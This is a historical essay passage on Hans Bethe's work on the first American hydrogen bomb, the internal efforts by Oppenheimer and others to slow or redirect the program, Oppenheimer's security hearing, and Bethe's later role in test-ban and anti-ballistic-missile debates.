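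The value of being first is harder to judge. At the hearing Bethe also defended his earlier wish to negotiate with the Soviet Union before going ahead. He would have allowed perhaps six months or a year for talks while some American research continued, and he believed the United States could accept a Soviet head start of that length. The American stock of atomic bombs was growing, so the country would not be defenceless even if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first.

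A country that can safely wait a year for its bomb does not need it as soon as possible. Bethe could have replied that in 1951 there were no negotiations worth waiting for, and that nobody knew how much progress the Soviets had made. Still, he himself thought a delay of several months would not have been a disaster.

### Eight months on the Mike device

By the end of the summer of 1951, Los Alamos was fully committed to the new design. In September the laboratory's leaders urged Teller, the design's strongest advocate, to direct the theoretical work on Mike. He wanted to hold the test a few months earlier than they thought possible, disliked some of the people he would work with, and doubted that they could do the job. He left the laboratory, which had to complete the design without him.

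Bethe worked at Los Alamos from February to September 1952, which he told the board was a critical period in preparing for the test. Major difficulties had appeared in Mike's theoretical design early that year. In the essay he wrote that the laboratory's "splendid group of scientists" solved all of them and completed the design by June, in good time for the test on 1 November. During the same months the laboratory worked out the concepts for the devices of its next Pacific test series, Castle, which it hoped would produce a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Bethe also had to spend some time writing the secret history for Dean, which was meant to counter Teller's campaign for a second laboratory.

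Accounts of Bethe's contribution differ a good deal. Garwin and von Hippel write that he led the theoretical program to develop thermonuclear weapons, as he had for the fission bomb. According to Garwin and Gottfried, he headed the "theoretical megaton group" and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953. Bethe was more modest at the hearing, where he said only that he believed others had recognized his work as a contribution.

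Later he joked about it. "I did very little," he says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He thought his main contribution had been to point out in a meeting that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, not 2.5. The engineers had been using 2.5, so their dimensions in inches and centimetres never agreed.

Correcting a conversion factor would not have required a physicist of Bethe's standing for eight months, and his regret about the bomb gave him some reason to play down his part in it. The accounts that give him a larger role also call for some caution. Both are tributes published in the year he died, and Garwin helped write both. Garwin had worked on Mike himself, so he was in a position to know what Bethe did, but neither article names a problem that Bethe solved, possibly because of secrecy.

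In an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Marshall Rosenbluth, who worked on the theory of the bomb at Los Alamos in these years, credited Teller with most of the key insights and praised Carson Mark for getting good work out of the theoretical division. He did not describe Bethe's part, and Rhodes, who interviewed him, did not ask about it, so the interview leaves Bethe's role unclear. Bethe was probably one of the people directing the theory at its hardest stage, while the solutions came from the group as a whole.

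### Would somebody else have done it?

Bethe said in 1968 that if he had not worked on the bomb, somebody else would have. The same is true of most jobs, so whether this excuses him depends on how well and how soon the other person would have done the work.

Replaceability can be measured by the difference between a person's contribution and a substitute's. The smaller the difference, the more replaceable the person. Suppose that Los Alamos, which finished Mike's theoretical design in June 1952 with Bethe's help, would have finished it in September with the best available substitute. (The September date is invented.) Bethe then brought the design forward by three months, however much of the work he did. If the substitute would also have finished in June, Bethe made no difference at all. The substitute might have to leave other work undone, which also counts. Finally, Bethe's presence may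 have brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. His effect on the program was therefore:

(his contribution − the substitute's contribution) + the contribution of people who came because of him

Much of the evidence suggests the first part was small. According to Bradbury's figures, quoted by Bethe, the theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 and had more than 50 by 1954. Wheeler's group in Princeton was working on the same problems. Fast electronic computers became available in 1951 and 1952, and did in days what would have taken Los Alamos months in 1947.

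Rosenbluth recalled that the designers overbuilt Mike because it did not have to fit in an aircraft and they wanted to leave as little as possible to chance. The device could therefore tolerate some mistakes in the theory, so the extra accuracy of an outstanding theorist mattered less than it would have in a practical weapon.

Some of the best evidence that Bethe would have been hard to replace comes from Bethe himself. He told the board that his mind was very different from Teller's, and that a successful project needed both kinds. Teller was good at brilliant inventions, he said, but needed somebody else to establish the facts and weed out the bad ideas. The growing staff list is weak evidence of how many people could do this second job. Rosenbluth remembered that when he first worked at Los Alamos, in the summers of 1948 and 1949, Teller was the only first-class senior theorist there.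 By early 1952 Teller had left, and Fermi had not been available to take charge. Mark and Wheeler already had groups to run, so giving Bethe's work to either of them would have left a gap in other work.

Mike went off on schedule without Teller partly because others were willing to do the work he had turned down. One of them was Bethe, who had called the bomb morally wrong but in early 1952 helped fill the gap left by Teller, who had wanted it built. Teller's departure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nobody was indispensable.

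Los Alamos had gone through something similar during the war, when Teller declined to take charge of a major set of calculations for the atomic bomb and Bethe had to find other people to do them. Partly for this reason, the laboratory brought in members of the British atomic energy team. Rudolf Peierls led their theoretical group, and Klaus Fuchs was one of its hardest workers. The substitutes did the job, but Fuchs also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which shows that a substitute can affect a project in ways unrelated to how well he does the work.

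Bethe's absence would probably have delayed the Mike test by some weeks or months, but not prevented it. This is a guess, since no known document shows how long the design would have taken without him.

Bethe could not fully justify his work both by the need to win the race and by the argument that others could have done it without him. Any time he saved helped the United States to be first, but it also brought forward a weapon that he described in 1954 as a calamity.

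Late in life, Bethe put much more weight on individual refusal. In a 1995 statement for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, which Garwin and von Hippel quote, he said that individual scientists could still influence weapons development "by withholding their skills". He was asking weapons scientists in every country to stop, and a government would find it much harder to replace all of them than one. But each of them could have given the answer Bethe gave in 1968.

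### What his name was worth

Another theorist might have done Bethe's calculations, but the program could not have replaced his reputation. In March 1950 Bradbury complained to the AEC that the coolness of Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf was hurting recruitment. He is a good witness because he was reporting a practical problem as it happened. If Bethe's coolness kept people away, his return that summer should have attracted a few, or at least removed an excuse others had for not joining.

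Teller thought physicists like Oppenheimer had enormous influence. Time's *National Affairs* quotes his testimony that after the war Los Alamos needed "not even their own work, just moral support" from such people. He believed that with this support the laboratory could have kept at least as many people as it recruited with difficulty in 1949, and had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier.

Bethe rejected the idea that the country had lost those years. In the essay he argued that until 1950 or 1951 fission bombs were not good enough to set off a hydrogen bomb, and that any extra theorists would have spent their time on the classical Super. He also told the board that more people could not have sped up the program between January 1950 and early 1951, because nobody yet knew what to work on.

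If Bethe was right, his name did little to help the program during his first months back. It helped more in the spring of 1951, when Los Alamos had a sound design and plenty of work for newcomers. By then he also wanted the program to succeed.

People who came because of Bethe are hard to find. He told the board that he had supplied an assistant from among his own students, the only recruit who can be traced to him directly. He attributed the growth of the theoretical division to the expansion of graduate training after the war. Other things also drew people in. Rosenbluth, for example, came because Teller kept urging him to and because the arrest of Fuchs had alarmed him. In April 1951, after Bethe had been back for most of a year, Wheeler was still dismayed at how few theorists were working on the bomb, so Bethe's example cannot have had much effect by then.

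The Princeton meeting may have done more to encourage work on the bomb. Dean recalled that it brought enthusiasm throughout the program for the first time. The meeting was secret, so at first it could only have encouraged people already in the program. But anyone at Los Alamos who still had doubts could see that two of the bomb's most respected opponents now supported it.

### Why dissenters stay

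Many government officials later found themselves in a position similar to Bethe and Oppenheimer's. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966. In a 1968 *Atlantic* essay, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the Vietnam War had neither spoken out nor resigned.

One of his answers was the "effectiveness trap". An official's most valuable asset is his reputation for being effective. He may lose it if he fights the current policy, so he gives way in order to have influence on the next issue. Resigning looks even worse, because he would give up whatever small chance he has of preventing something bad. He can reason this way about every issue, and may never reach the one he meant to fight over.

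Thomson also described how governments domesticate their dissenters. When colleagues invite a doubter to state his objections, he feels that he has done his duty and they feel that they have heard the other side, and the policy continues.

By Dean's account, Oppenheimer offered to leave the GAC because he might have lost influence, not because the hydrogen bomb was going ahead. Dean testified that Oppenheimer came to him in the autumn of 1950 and said that their disagreement over the bomb had perhaps hurt his effectiveness on the committee, and that he would leave if Dean thought so. Dean replied that it might have in some people's opinion but not in his, and that both the committee and the AEC would be worse off without him, and Oppenheimer stayed.

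Thomson's trap explains Bethe less well. Thomson pointed out that American officials who resign have no back benches from which to carry on in politics, as ministers do in a parliamentary system. But Bethe could return to his professorship at Cornell, and in 1950 he had shown that he could reach the public through magazines and television. Leaving would still have ended his access to secret information and reduced his standing with the people who ran the program.

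The economist Albert Hirschman gave a more general account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who dislike what their organization is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. But leaders listen more carefully if they think a critic might leave. Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay and argued that official dissenters usually gave up the threat to leave in advance, by agreeing to behave as members of the team.

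Hirschman also explained why some organizations are especially hard to leave. A physicist who leaves a weapons program still has to live in a world with the weapon, whereas a customer who dislikes a product can buy another and forget about it. The more dangerous the program becomes, the more strongly the physicist may feel he must stay to prevent the worst. Hirschman saw some value in this when governments could do enormous damage, since somebody sensible might still be inside when a crisis came, but only if that person spoke up. He thought too many people in government failed to resign.

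On Hirschman's account, Bethe's voice should have been strongest in early 1952. Teller had left the laboratory, Mike's design was in trouble, and few theorists there were of Bethe's rank. Two years earlier, Bethe had said that the government should at the very least promise not to use the bomb first. It had not done so, and he could have demanded that promise in return for his help. Bradbury had no power to make it, and Truman would very likely have refused. But Bethe cooperated fully, and there is no sign that he set this or any other condition.

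### No condition for leaving

None of the American opponents who helped with the bomb is known to have decided in advance what would make him stop. In February 1950 Bethe named two things that might justify the work, a war and a Soviet bomb, but he does not seem to have set any condition for quitting.

His two main reasons for working on the bomb made it difficult to find a stopping point, because no result at Los Alamos could have given him a reason to leave. As long as the bomb looked doubtful, he could stay to prove it impossible, and once it looked feasible, he could stay to make sure the United States had it first.

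In 1954 Bethe wrote that he was still cooperating because of the arms race, and warned that the American lead might not last. He could have decided in advance to stop after the United States tested a bomb in November 1952, or after the fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, but he did not. His 1982 comments on the bomb's history list him as a consultant to Los Alamos from 1946 to the time of publication. He did not spend all those years on hydrogen bombs, but he never again broke away as he had in 1949.

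Rosenbluth had not opposed the bomb, but he came closer to having a point at which he would stop working on it. He recalled that he and his colleagues did some soul-searching after the Mike test, and that in a way they would all have liked it to fail, provided that the cause was physics and not their own stupidity. Stalin died a few months later, and Rosenbluth thought that the new Soviet leaders were more rational and that disarmament was worth trying. By then Los Alamos had also designed a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and he did not believe that further improvements would make a real difference to deterrence. He moved into research on controlled fusion. He may never have set a condition for stopping in advance, but he stopped when he thought his reason for working on the bomb no longer held.

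At the 1954 hearing, Marks asked Bethe what had become of the inner troubles that had made him refuse Teller's invitation. Bethe answered that he had not resolved them. "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing," he said, "but I have done it." When Marks asked what he meant, Bethe said that he had helped create a still more formidable weapon and that he did not think it solved any of the country's problems.

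By saying "maybe", Bethe was expressing a doubt rather than confessing to a wrong. He probably meant it, since a defence witness at that hearing had nothing to gain by admitting to misgivings. He testified on 19 April 1954, during the Castle tests in the Pacific, where the United States was exploding devices that Los Alamos had begun to design during his eight months there.

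## Attempts to slow or redirect the program from inside

Opponents who helped with the hydrogen bomb without setting conditions could still argue about how fast the work should go and what else Los Alamos should do. Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the AEC, and Bethe could write directly to Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman. Between autumn 1950 and autumn 1952, they and their allies tried several times to delay the bomb or shift effort to other weapons. The bomb's supporters increasingly treated this advice as obstruction.

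### Fission weapons first

In the autumn of 1950 the GAC complained that work on the Super was getting in the way of fission weapons. That winter Oppenheimer, who chaired the GAC, also chaired a ten-man panel on long-range objectives. According to Galison and Bernstein, its members argued that the Korean War had shown the value of fission weapons in small wars as well as all-out ones, and that Los Alamos should keep making them smaller and more efficient. They called the hydrogen bomb a long-range project that was unlikely to succeed within five years, whereas in October 1949 the GAC had given it a better than even chance of doing so.

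The advice suited the moment, because only fission bombs could have been used in an immediate war. Chinese troops were driving back the American-led forces in Korea, and Truman had implied at a press conference that he might use atomic bombs there. On 6 December Senator McMahon telephoned Dean, his former law partner, and asked where he would be if the Soviets "hit tonight".

Estimates of how many atomic bombs the country would have to give up for each hydrogen bomb had also risen sharply in a year. In 1949 DuBridge had estimated that each hydrogen bomb would use enough material and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs. In November 1950 Dean warned the congressional committee on atomic energy that the country might have to give up 100 or 150 atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb.

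Along with opponents of the bomb, the panel that produced the report included three generals who usually supported it and Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for it in 1949. Alvarez later claimed that Oppenheimer had duped him and that he had not understood the report. The passages that Galison and Bernstein quote are quite plain, so his claim is hard to believe unless he read them carelessly.

The report had little effect. The theorists at Los Alamos were already putting the Super aside to prepare for the George test, so little work remained to slow down. In March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed a practical design, which undercut the panel's argument that the bomb was impractical. The panel had been right about the classical Super but wrong about the five years, since the Mike test came less than two years later.

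### The fight over a second laboratory

Teller had fallen out with the leaders of Los Alamos and wanted a new laboratory for thermonuclear weapons. He spent only two weeks at Los Alamos between mid-October 1951 and mid-April 1952. Oppenheimer and Dean opposed his plan, and in 1951 the GAC advised that Los Alamos could handle both fission and hydrogen bombs. Some critics thought a second laboratory would hinder Los Alamos's work.

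Bethe joined the dispute in May 1952, when he sent Dean his secret history of the program. He argued in it that the work had gone as fast as it could, and cited the date of the Mike test as evidence. Teller had wanted to hold the test four to six months before the November date Los Alamos chose. Design problems that appeared in March 1952 forced a late change to the device. Bethe wrote that on Teller's schedule the theorists could not have made the change and the test would very probably have failed.

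Bethe wrote that "another competent laboratory" would be useful for some of the component tests needed to make the bomb lighter. He may have meant an existing laboratory rather than a new one set up to satisfy Teller, but the remark weakened his case.

The AEC established the second laboratory at Livermore in July, less than two months after Bethe wrote. In his 1954 essay, Bethe complained that the leaders of Los Alamos had lost time countering Teller's "agitation" while Mike was at a critical stage. He also argued that Livermore could not have sped up the first deliverable hydrogen bombs, because Los Alamos had planned the essential work for the 1954 tests before the new laboratory existed. Until the autumn of 1954, every successful thermonuclear weapon came from Los Alamos. Bethe seems to have been right that the first hydrogen bombs did not need a second laboratory. In 1982 he added that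 Livermore had since contributed greatly to nuclear weapons.

Bethe and Oppenheimer were resisting Teller, but Bethe at least was not trying to slow the bomb. He defended Los Alamos because he thought it was building the bomb as fast as anybody could. If he had won, the country would have had one nuclear weapons laboratory instead of two, which might have restrained later weapons development more than a short delay to the Mike test would have. But Bethe did not give this as a reason, and nothing he wrote in 1952 suggests he had it in mind.

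### Bethe's letter about the election

On 9 September 1952, near the end of his eight months at Los Alamos, Bethe wrote to Dean asking him to postpone the Mike test. The laboratory had set the test for 1 November, three days before the presidential election. Bethe said the date had worried him since he arrived in February. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data prints long extracts from the letter.

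He trusted the two candidates, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, not to exploit the test, but he was less sure of members of Congress and newspaper columnists. Careless talk during the campaign might turn atomic weapons into a party issue. Worse, it might persuade the public that the country was now invincible and could risk a major war. Officials would find that belief hard to correct because some of their best arguments were secret.

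Bethe worried most about the reaction abroad. He expected news of the bomb to frighten Western Europe rather than reassure it, and thought a few belligerent remarks by Americans could convince people friendly to the United States that it was preparing for war. That would help Communist propaganda and make neutrality more attractive to European governments.

He wanted Dean to wait until at least 5 November, and preferably until 15 November. He thought a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the laboratory's thermonuclear program. He also wanted the candidates to know about the test beforehand, and suggested that Oppenheimer tell them.

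In the published extracts, Bethe asks for the test to be delayed by days or weeks and does not question whether it should take place at all. He had called the weapon morally wrong in February 1950, but even an enthusiastic supporter of the bomb could have accepted his reasons for the delay.

Truman also wanted to move the test back a few days, until after the 1952 election. The AEC's advisers concluded that even a short postponement would be too wasteful, and he chose not to overrule them. They and Bethe could both have been right about how wasteful a delay would be, since Bethe was writing about the laboratory's program and the advisers may have been thinking of the expedition waiting in the Pacific.

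The AEC tried to keep the test out of the news instead. According to the AEC report filed by Fields (1952), its director of military application, Mike exploded at 7.15 a.m. on 1 November, still the afternoon of 31 October in Washington. Some journalists knew within hours, but the first newspaper stories appeared on 7 November, after the election, and the bomb never became a campaign issue. Bethe had been right that the news would leak, but newspapers published it too late to cause the trouble he expected.

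### The proposal to give up the test

A second group tried to stop the test altogether. In the spring of 1952 Secretary of State Acheson appointed a panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, to study arms control. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the other members as Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war; Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency; Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. None of them was building the bomb, but they were government consultants whose advice Acheson had requested.

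The panel advised the United States to call off its first full-scale test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban all thermonuclear tests. Its members reasoned that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a test ban would in practice ban the bomb. They thought such an agreement might still be possible before the first test.

A test ban, like the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949, could have worked without inspectors. But the two governments would have had to agree on which tests to ban. A ban on every test involving fusion would have ended work on boosted fission weapons, which the GAC itself had recommended. A ban limited to very large explosions would have been easier to check but would have allowed much research to continue.

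The panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the strategic and political power they thought the bomb would bring. Even Smyth had come to support building it.

The panel failed even though the government was willing to hear its case. In a memorandum printed with the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), officials wrote that September that they did not want to appear to suppress any report the panel might make. They also saw no necessary connection between the elections and the panel's work. But the panel's members had to make their case in secret and could not look for allies among the public or in Congress.

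The New York Review of Books suggested in an essay on this period that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb. Stalin might well have refused, but the United States would have lost little by asking if the Mike test had gone ahead on schedule in the meantime. The panel, however, wanted to ask before the test, while the United States still had something to give up.

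### The large fission bomb

Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested King, the most powerful all-fission bomb in the world. It released about forty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Some of its designers had thought of it as a possible substitute in case the hydrogen bomb failed.

An opponent of the hydrogen bomb could make a good military case for a large fission bomb like King. In his May 1952 history, Bethe wrote that a 500-kiloton fission bomb was in the design stage and that a one-megaton bomb, twice as powerful, seemed entirely feasible. He thought the energies of practical fission and fusion bombs had come "rather close to each other", while fusion bombs remained far more complicated and would probably be heavier. Mike, the fusion test device, weighed 80 tons, and he expected a usable weapon to take at least another year and a half to two years after the test.

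The difference in damage was smaller still, because blast damage grows more slowly than energy. King could destroy only about twelve times the area that the Hiroshima bomb could. The first American hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, tested in March 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons, thirty times King's 500 kilotons. It could destroy about ten times the area that King could, but few targets were large enough to need this.

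King's success did not reduce enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Mike had already worked, so nobody needed a substitute for a failed design. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Teller also believed that a country with the only hydrogen bombs would have a psychological and diplomatic advantage that no number of other weapons could match.

King was also an awkward alternative for anyone whose objection was moral. Bethe argued in 1950 that atomic bombs still had military targets and hydrogen bombs did not, but that distinction is much harder to defend for a fission bomb of King's size. Replacing the hydrogen bomb with King would have limited how large the weapons could become, but the United States would still have had a bomb for destroying cities.

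### Advice or sabotage?

In February 1951 Strauss told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the program. Frederic de Hoffmann, a physicist who worked with Teller, complained more mildly to Dean that Oppenheimer had been very effective at discouraging people from getting too enthusiastic, and that he wanted the work to follow a leisurely course.

Dean did not defend Oppenheimer, but he told Strauss that the people doing the work believed in it. He also mentioned three ways to speed it up: creating a separate division for the bomb at Los Alamos with an enthusiast in charge, moving some of the design work to Princeton, and having the AEC set up a second laboratory. All three had happened by July 1952, the last over Dean's objections. Opponents had hoped to restrain the program, but their influence gave its supporters another argument for moving work away from the doubters.

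By the spring of 1952 the complaints had reached the FBI and the White House. Kenneth Pitzer, a chemist who had been the AEC's director of research, told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal and was using his chairmanship of the GAC to impede the work. When agents asked for evidence, Pitzer said that Oppenheimer had persuaded outstanding scientists not to take part. Pitzer and three other chemists wrote separately to Truman as part of a campaign to deny Oppenheimer another term. One of them, Wendell Latimer, warned the president about Oppenheimer's "mystic pacifist philosophy", although Oppenheimer had spent years recommending more and better fission bombs.

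Teller also talked to the FBI that spring. He said he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but suggested that Oppenheimer might resent any weapon that improved on his own achievement. Teller hoped the government would remove Oppenheimer from all military work. He also claimed that Oppenheimer had sent Bethe to Los Alamos to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. At Teller's request, the FBI left this claim out of its letters to other officials. Teller feared he would have to give up his work for the AEC if other scientists learned what he had said. In the history he completed that May, Bethe described Teller as a personal friend of twenty-five years.

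Bethe later denied that anyone had sent him, but Teller was nearly right about his purpose in 1950. By 1952 Bethe was working hard to make the bomb succeed, but someone who knew only that he had once hoped to prove it impossible could reasonably have doubted his technical advice. Oppenheimer's advice was open to the same doubt. Ulam recalled that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad" to hear about the problems with the classical Super. His pleasure did not make the calculations wrong, but because of it people could more easily suspect him of using them as an excuse.

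The facts do not support the charge of sabotage. Much of the 1950 advice was based on results from Ulam and von Neumann, who had not opposed the bomb, and Oppenheimer backed the Teller–Ulam design once it existed. His lack of enthusiasm may have discouraged some people from joining the program in 1950, but the program had no workable design for them to develop then.

### Oppenheimer's removal

Oppenheimer's other advice made him enemies in the air force. Early in 1952 he helped write the report of Project Vista, a secret study led by DuBridge. The Vista report recommended that the United States prepare for a war with small atomic weapons and rely less on bombing cities, and it implied that the hydrogen bomb was unimportant. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter and his senior officers saw this as an attack on the air force's main role. They looked into Oppenheimer's left-wing past and tried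 to bar him from top-secret documents.

The GAC terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ended that summer, and Truman did not reappoint them. In May Conant had written in his diary that some of "the boys" had their axe out for all three. Oppenheimer remained a government consultant and continued to chair the State Department panel until January 1953.

Oppenheimer was in much greater danger once Eisenhower took office. Strauss became the president's adviser on atomic energy and then, in July 1953, chairman of the AEC. After the Soviet test in August, Strauss felt sure that Oppenheimer and Conant had been dangerously wrong, and he soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

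According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), one of the complaints that led to Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing was that he and Bush had urged Secretary of State Acheson to delay the first hydrogen bomb test. Acheson had appointed both men to advise him on arms control, so Oppenheimer was in trouble partly for advice that Acheson had asked him to give.

All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but so had five who testified in his favour, including Dean, Bradbury and von Neumann. The testimony of these five is especially useful because they had wanted the bomb to succeed and had seen the program from the inside. Bradbury, who ran the laboratory, would have been among the first to notice if Oppenheimer had been sabotaging the work.

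Teller's testimony probably did Oppenheimer the most harm because of Teller's prestige. He said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". Many physicists never forgave him for it.

At the hearing Bethe defended Oppenheimer's unpopular advice as an act of loyalty. He said that when Oppenheimer disagreed with other people, it was because he had thought more deeply about the consequences, and that offering such insight showed "particular loyalty". A government ought to want this from its advisers, since one who always agrees with a decision is of little use to the people making it, but the hearing showed that this government was far from wanting it.

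The hearing board found against Oppenheimer by two votes to one. The dissenter, Ward Evans, called the verdict a black mark on the country's escutcheon, but Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* point out that he did not try to answer the majority's arguments in his dissent. The AEC confirmed the decision on 28 June 1954, with Smyth the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb did a great deal to bring about the hearing, but the AEC majority's formal reasons for denying him clearance were his character and past associations rather than his advice about it.

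Bethe went on working as a consultant even though he had attacked the bomb in public, which Oppenheimer had mostly avoided. Bethe had never held a position like the chairmanship of the GAC, from which an opponent could use policy advice to get in the way of the program's supporters. They found his calculations useful, and by 1952 he was visibly helping with Mike.

The charge of delay continued after the hearing. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reported two journalists' conclusion that opposition to the bomb had helped cause unnecessary delays, and that the country had nearly lost its nuclear superiority as a result. Bethe wrote his 1954 essay to answer a book that made similar charges, but the government classified the essay and did not release it until about 1980. Classification protected technical information, but it also kept one of the program's best-informed defenders from publishing his full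 account.

### Whether to build, and how

Some of this advice concerned whether the United States should have the hydrogen bomb. The rest concerned how and when to build it.

| Attempt | Type of advice | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to fission weapons, 1950–51 | How | Reports by the GAC and Oppenheimer's panel | The Teller–Ulam design overtook the advice |
| Prevent a second laboratory, 1951–52 | How | GAC advice and Bethe's history for Dean | The AEC founded Livermore |
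| Move Mike past the election, 1952 | When | Bethe's letter to Dean | Mike went ahead on schedule |
| Give up Mike and seek a test ban, 1952 | Whether | Acheson's panel of consultants | No support in Washington |
| Offer a large fission bomb as a substitute, 1952 | How, or possibly whether | Weapon design | King worked, but demand for the hydrogen bomb continued |

An adviser who argued unsuccessfully against building a weapon can still give honest advice on how to build it, but it is hard to separate that advice from the original objection. In 1950, some opponents of the hydrogen bomb called it a long-range project. This was a reasonable technical judgment, but it might have delayed the bomb for years if the government had accepted it. The State Department panel gave its proposal the modest title "The timing of the thermonuclear test", although its members hoped that neither the United States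 nor the Soviet Union would ever have the bomb. Some supporters of the bomb suspected that advice about timing concealed an objection to the weapon itself, and they were sometimes right.

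## Influence on later arms control

The AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, but Bethe kept his. By 1957 he was advising the White House, and he argued for limits on nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. He had hoped that being at Los Alamos would let him promote disarmament, and he got the chance to do so. It is less clear how much he achieved, or whether he needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to achieve it.

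### The test ban

A public campaign against nuclear testing began in 1954, when fallout from one of the Castle hydrogen bomb tests sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died.

Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Garwin and Gottfried count Bethe among its first members. Other biographies give 1956 as the year he joined but differ on when he left. PBS gives 1959, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe* gives 1964. He stayed on its strategic weapons panel after leaving the committee.

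Garwin and von Hippel write that Bethe "galvanized" the White House into considering a test ban. At his suggestion, the government set up a panel, which he chaired, to study whether the United States could verify a ban and would benefit from one. The panel produced the first design for a verification system. American, British and Soviet experts then met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that 180 seismic stations could detect underground explosions larger than five kilotons.

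Bethe attended only as an adviser to the American delegation, because opponents of a ban had objected to him. According to Physics Today, Eisenhower and his secretary of state tended to favour a ban, while the Defense Department, the AEC and a group of physicists around Teller and Ernest Lawrence opposed it. The delegation included one of the ban's opponents.

Teller and his colleagues soon found a way for a country to cheat on a test ban. If it exploded a bomb in a very large underground cavity, the surrounding rock would shake much less, and the seismic signal might be as much as seventy times weaker. They argued that a cavity 1,000 feet across could muffle an explosion of up to 300 kilotons. With a seventyfold reduction, the explosion would look like one of about four kilotons, just too small for the Geneva system to detect.

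Bethe was sceptical of Teller's idea until his own analysis showed that it was sound in principle. A physicist who chaired a White House panel on testing in space, on which both Bethe and Teller served, later agreed in APS Forum on Physics & Society that the theory was "undeniably correct". He added that the harder question was how anybody could dig such a cavity in secret and keep it from collapsing. Still, the idea had led the United States to demand more inspections on Soviet soil than the Soviet Union would accept, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground.

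For the second time, Teller had found a way around a technical obstacle that Bethe was counting on, and Bethe had confirmed that it worked. But Bethe disputed how much the risk of cheating should matter. In 1960 he wrote that "sometimes insistence on 100 percent security actually impairs our security".

The treaty ended fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, concede that the treaty "did little to slow the nuclear arms race", because the weapons laboratories could go on testing underground.

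Accounts of Bethe's role in the treaty vary with what the writer counts as the result. Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes the historian Silvan Schweber, who called him "one of the heroes" of the campaign that led to the treaty. The museum's biography says he helped negotiate it. PBS says the negotiations in which he took part failed, which is fair if their purpose was to end all testing. His main technical contribution was to the detection of underground explosions, the only kind the treaty still allowed.

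### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Bethe had more success against anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. PSAC's strategic panel concluded early on that an attacker could overwhelm such a system with decoys and disguised warheads for much less than the defence would cost. It also expected the other side to respond by building more missiles. When the Soviet Union put a defence around Moscow, the United States aimed additional missiles at the city.

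In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson gave in to political pressure and ordered a "thin" anti-ballistic missile system called Sentinel. His administration described it as a defence against China, which would not have intercontinental missiles for another eleven years. Bethe had already decided to oppose any such order publicly. In March 1968, after a security review, he and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat the system. He then testified to committees in both houses of Congress and privately advised several senators. On 3 March 1969 he told a packed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that he knew the audience opposed anti-ballistic missiles and that he had come to explain the reasons for opposing them.

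Many people opposed the Sentinel missile defence system because the Pentagon planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of Chicago, Boston, Seattle and other cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes a letter to Hans Bethe from a Seattle opponent named Mack. Newspapers had reported that the base would be five miles from the city centre and would have short-range interceptors originally designed to defend cities against a Soviet attack. Mack asked whether this "thin" defence was really the beginning of a thick one.

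Garwin and von Hippel say that the article educated hundreds of physicists, who took its arguments to their communities and to Congress, and that the uproar in the suburbs made Congress willing to listen. An obituary of Garwin, Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, goes further and attributes the outcome to the suburban opposition. President Richard Nixon had to negotiate, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, later reduced to one. The United States shut its site in 1976 after a few months of operation.

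Bethe probably deserves a substantial share of the credit. Residents who objected to warheads near their homes might have been satisfied if the Pentagon had moved the bases, but his article gave Congress a reason to reject the missile defence wherever the interceptors were based.

But the fight also had a downside, which Bethe described in the 1982 National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. In about 1967 his panel considered the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. All the members saw that it was dangerous. As long as each missile carried one warhead, an attacker needed at least one missile, and realistically two, to destroy an enemy missile in its silo, so striking first made no sense. A missile with ten warheads could destroy five silos, using two warheads on each.

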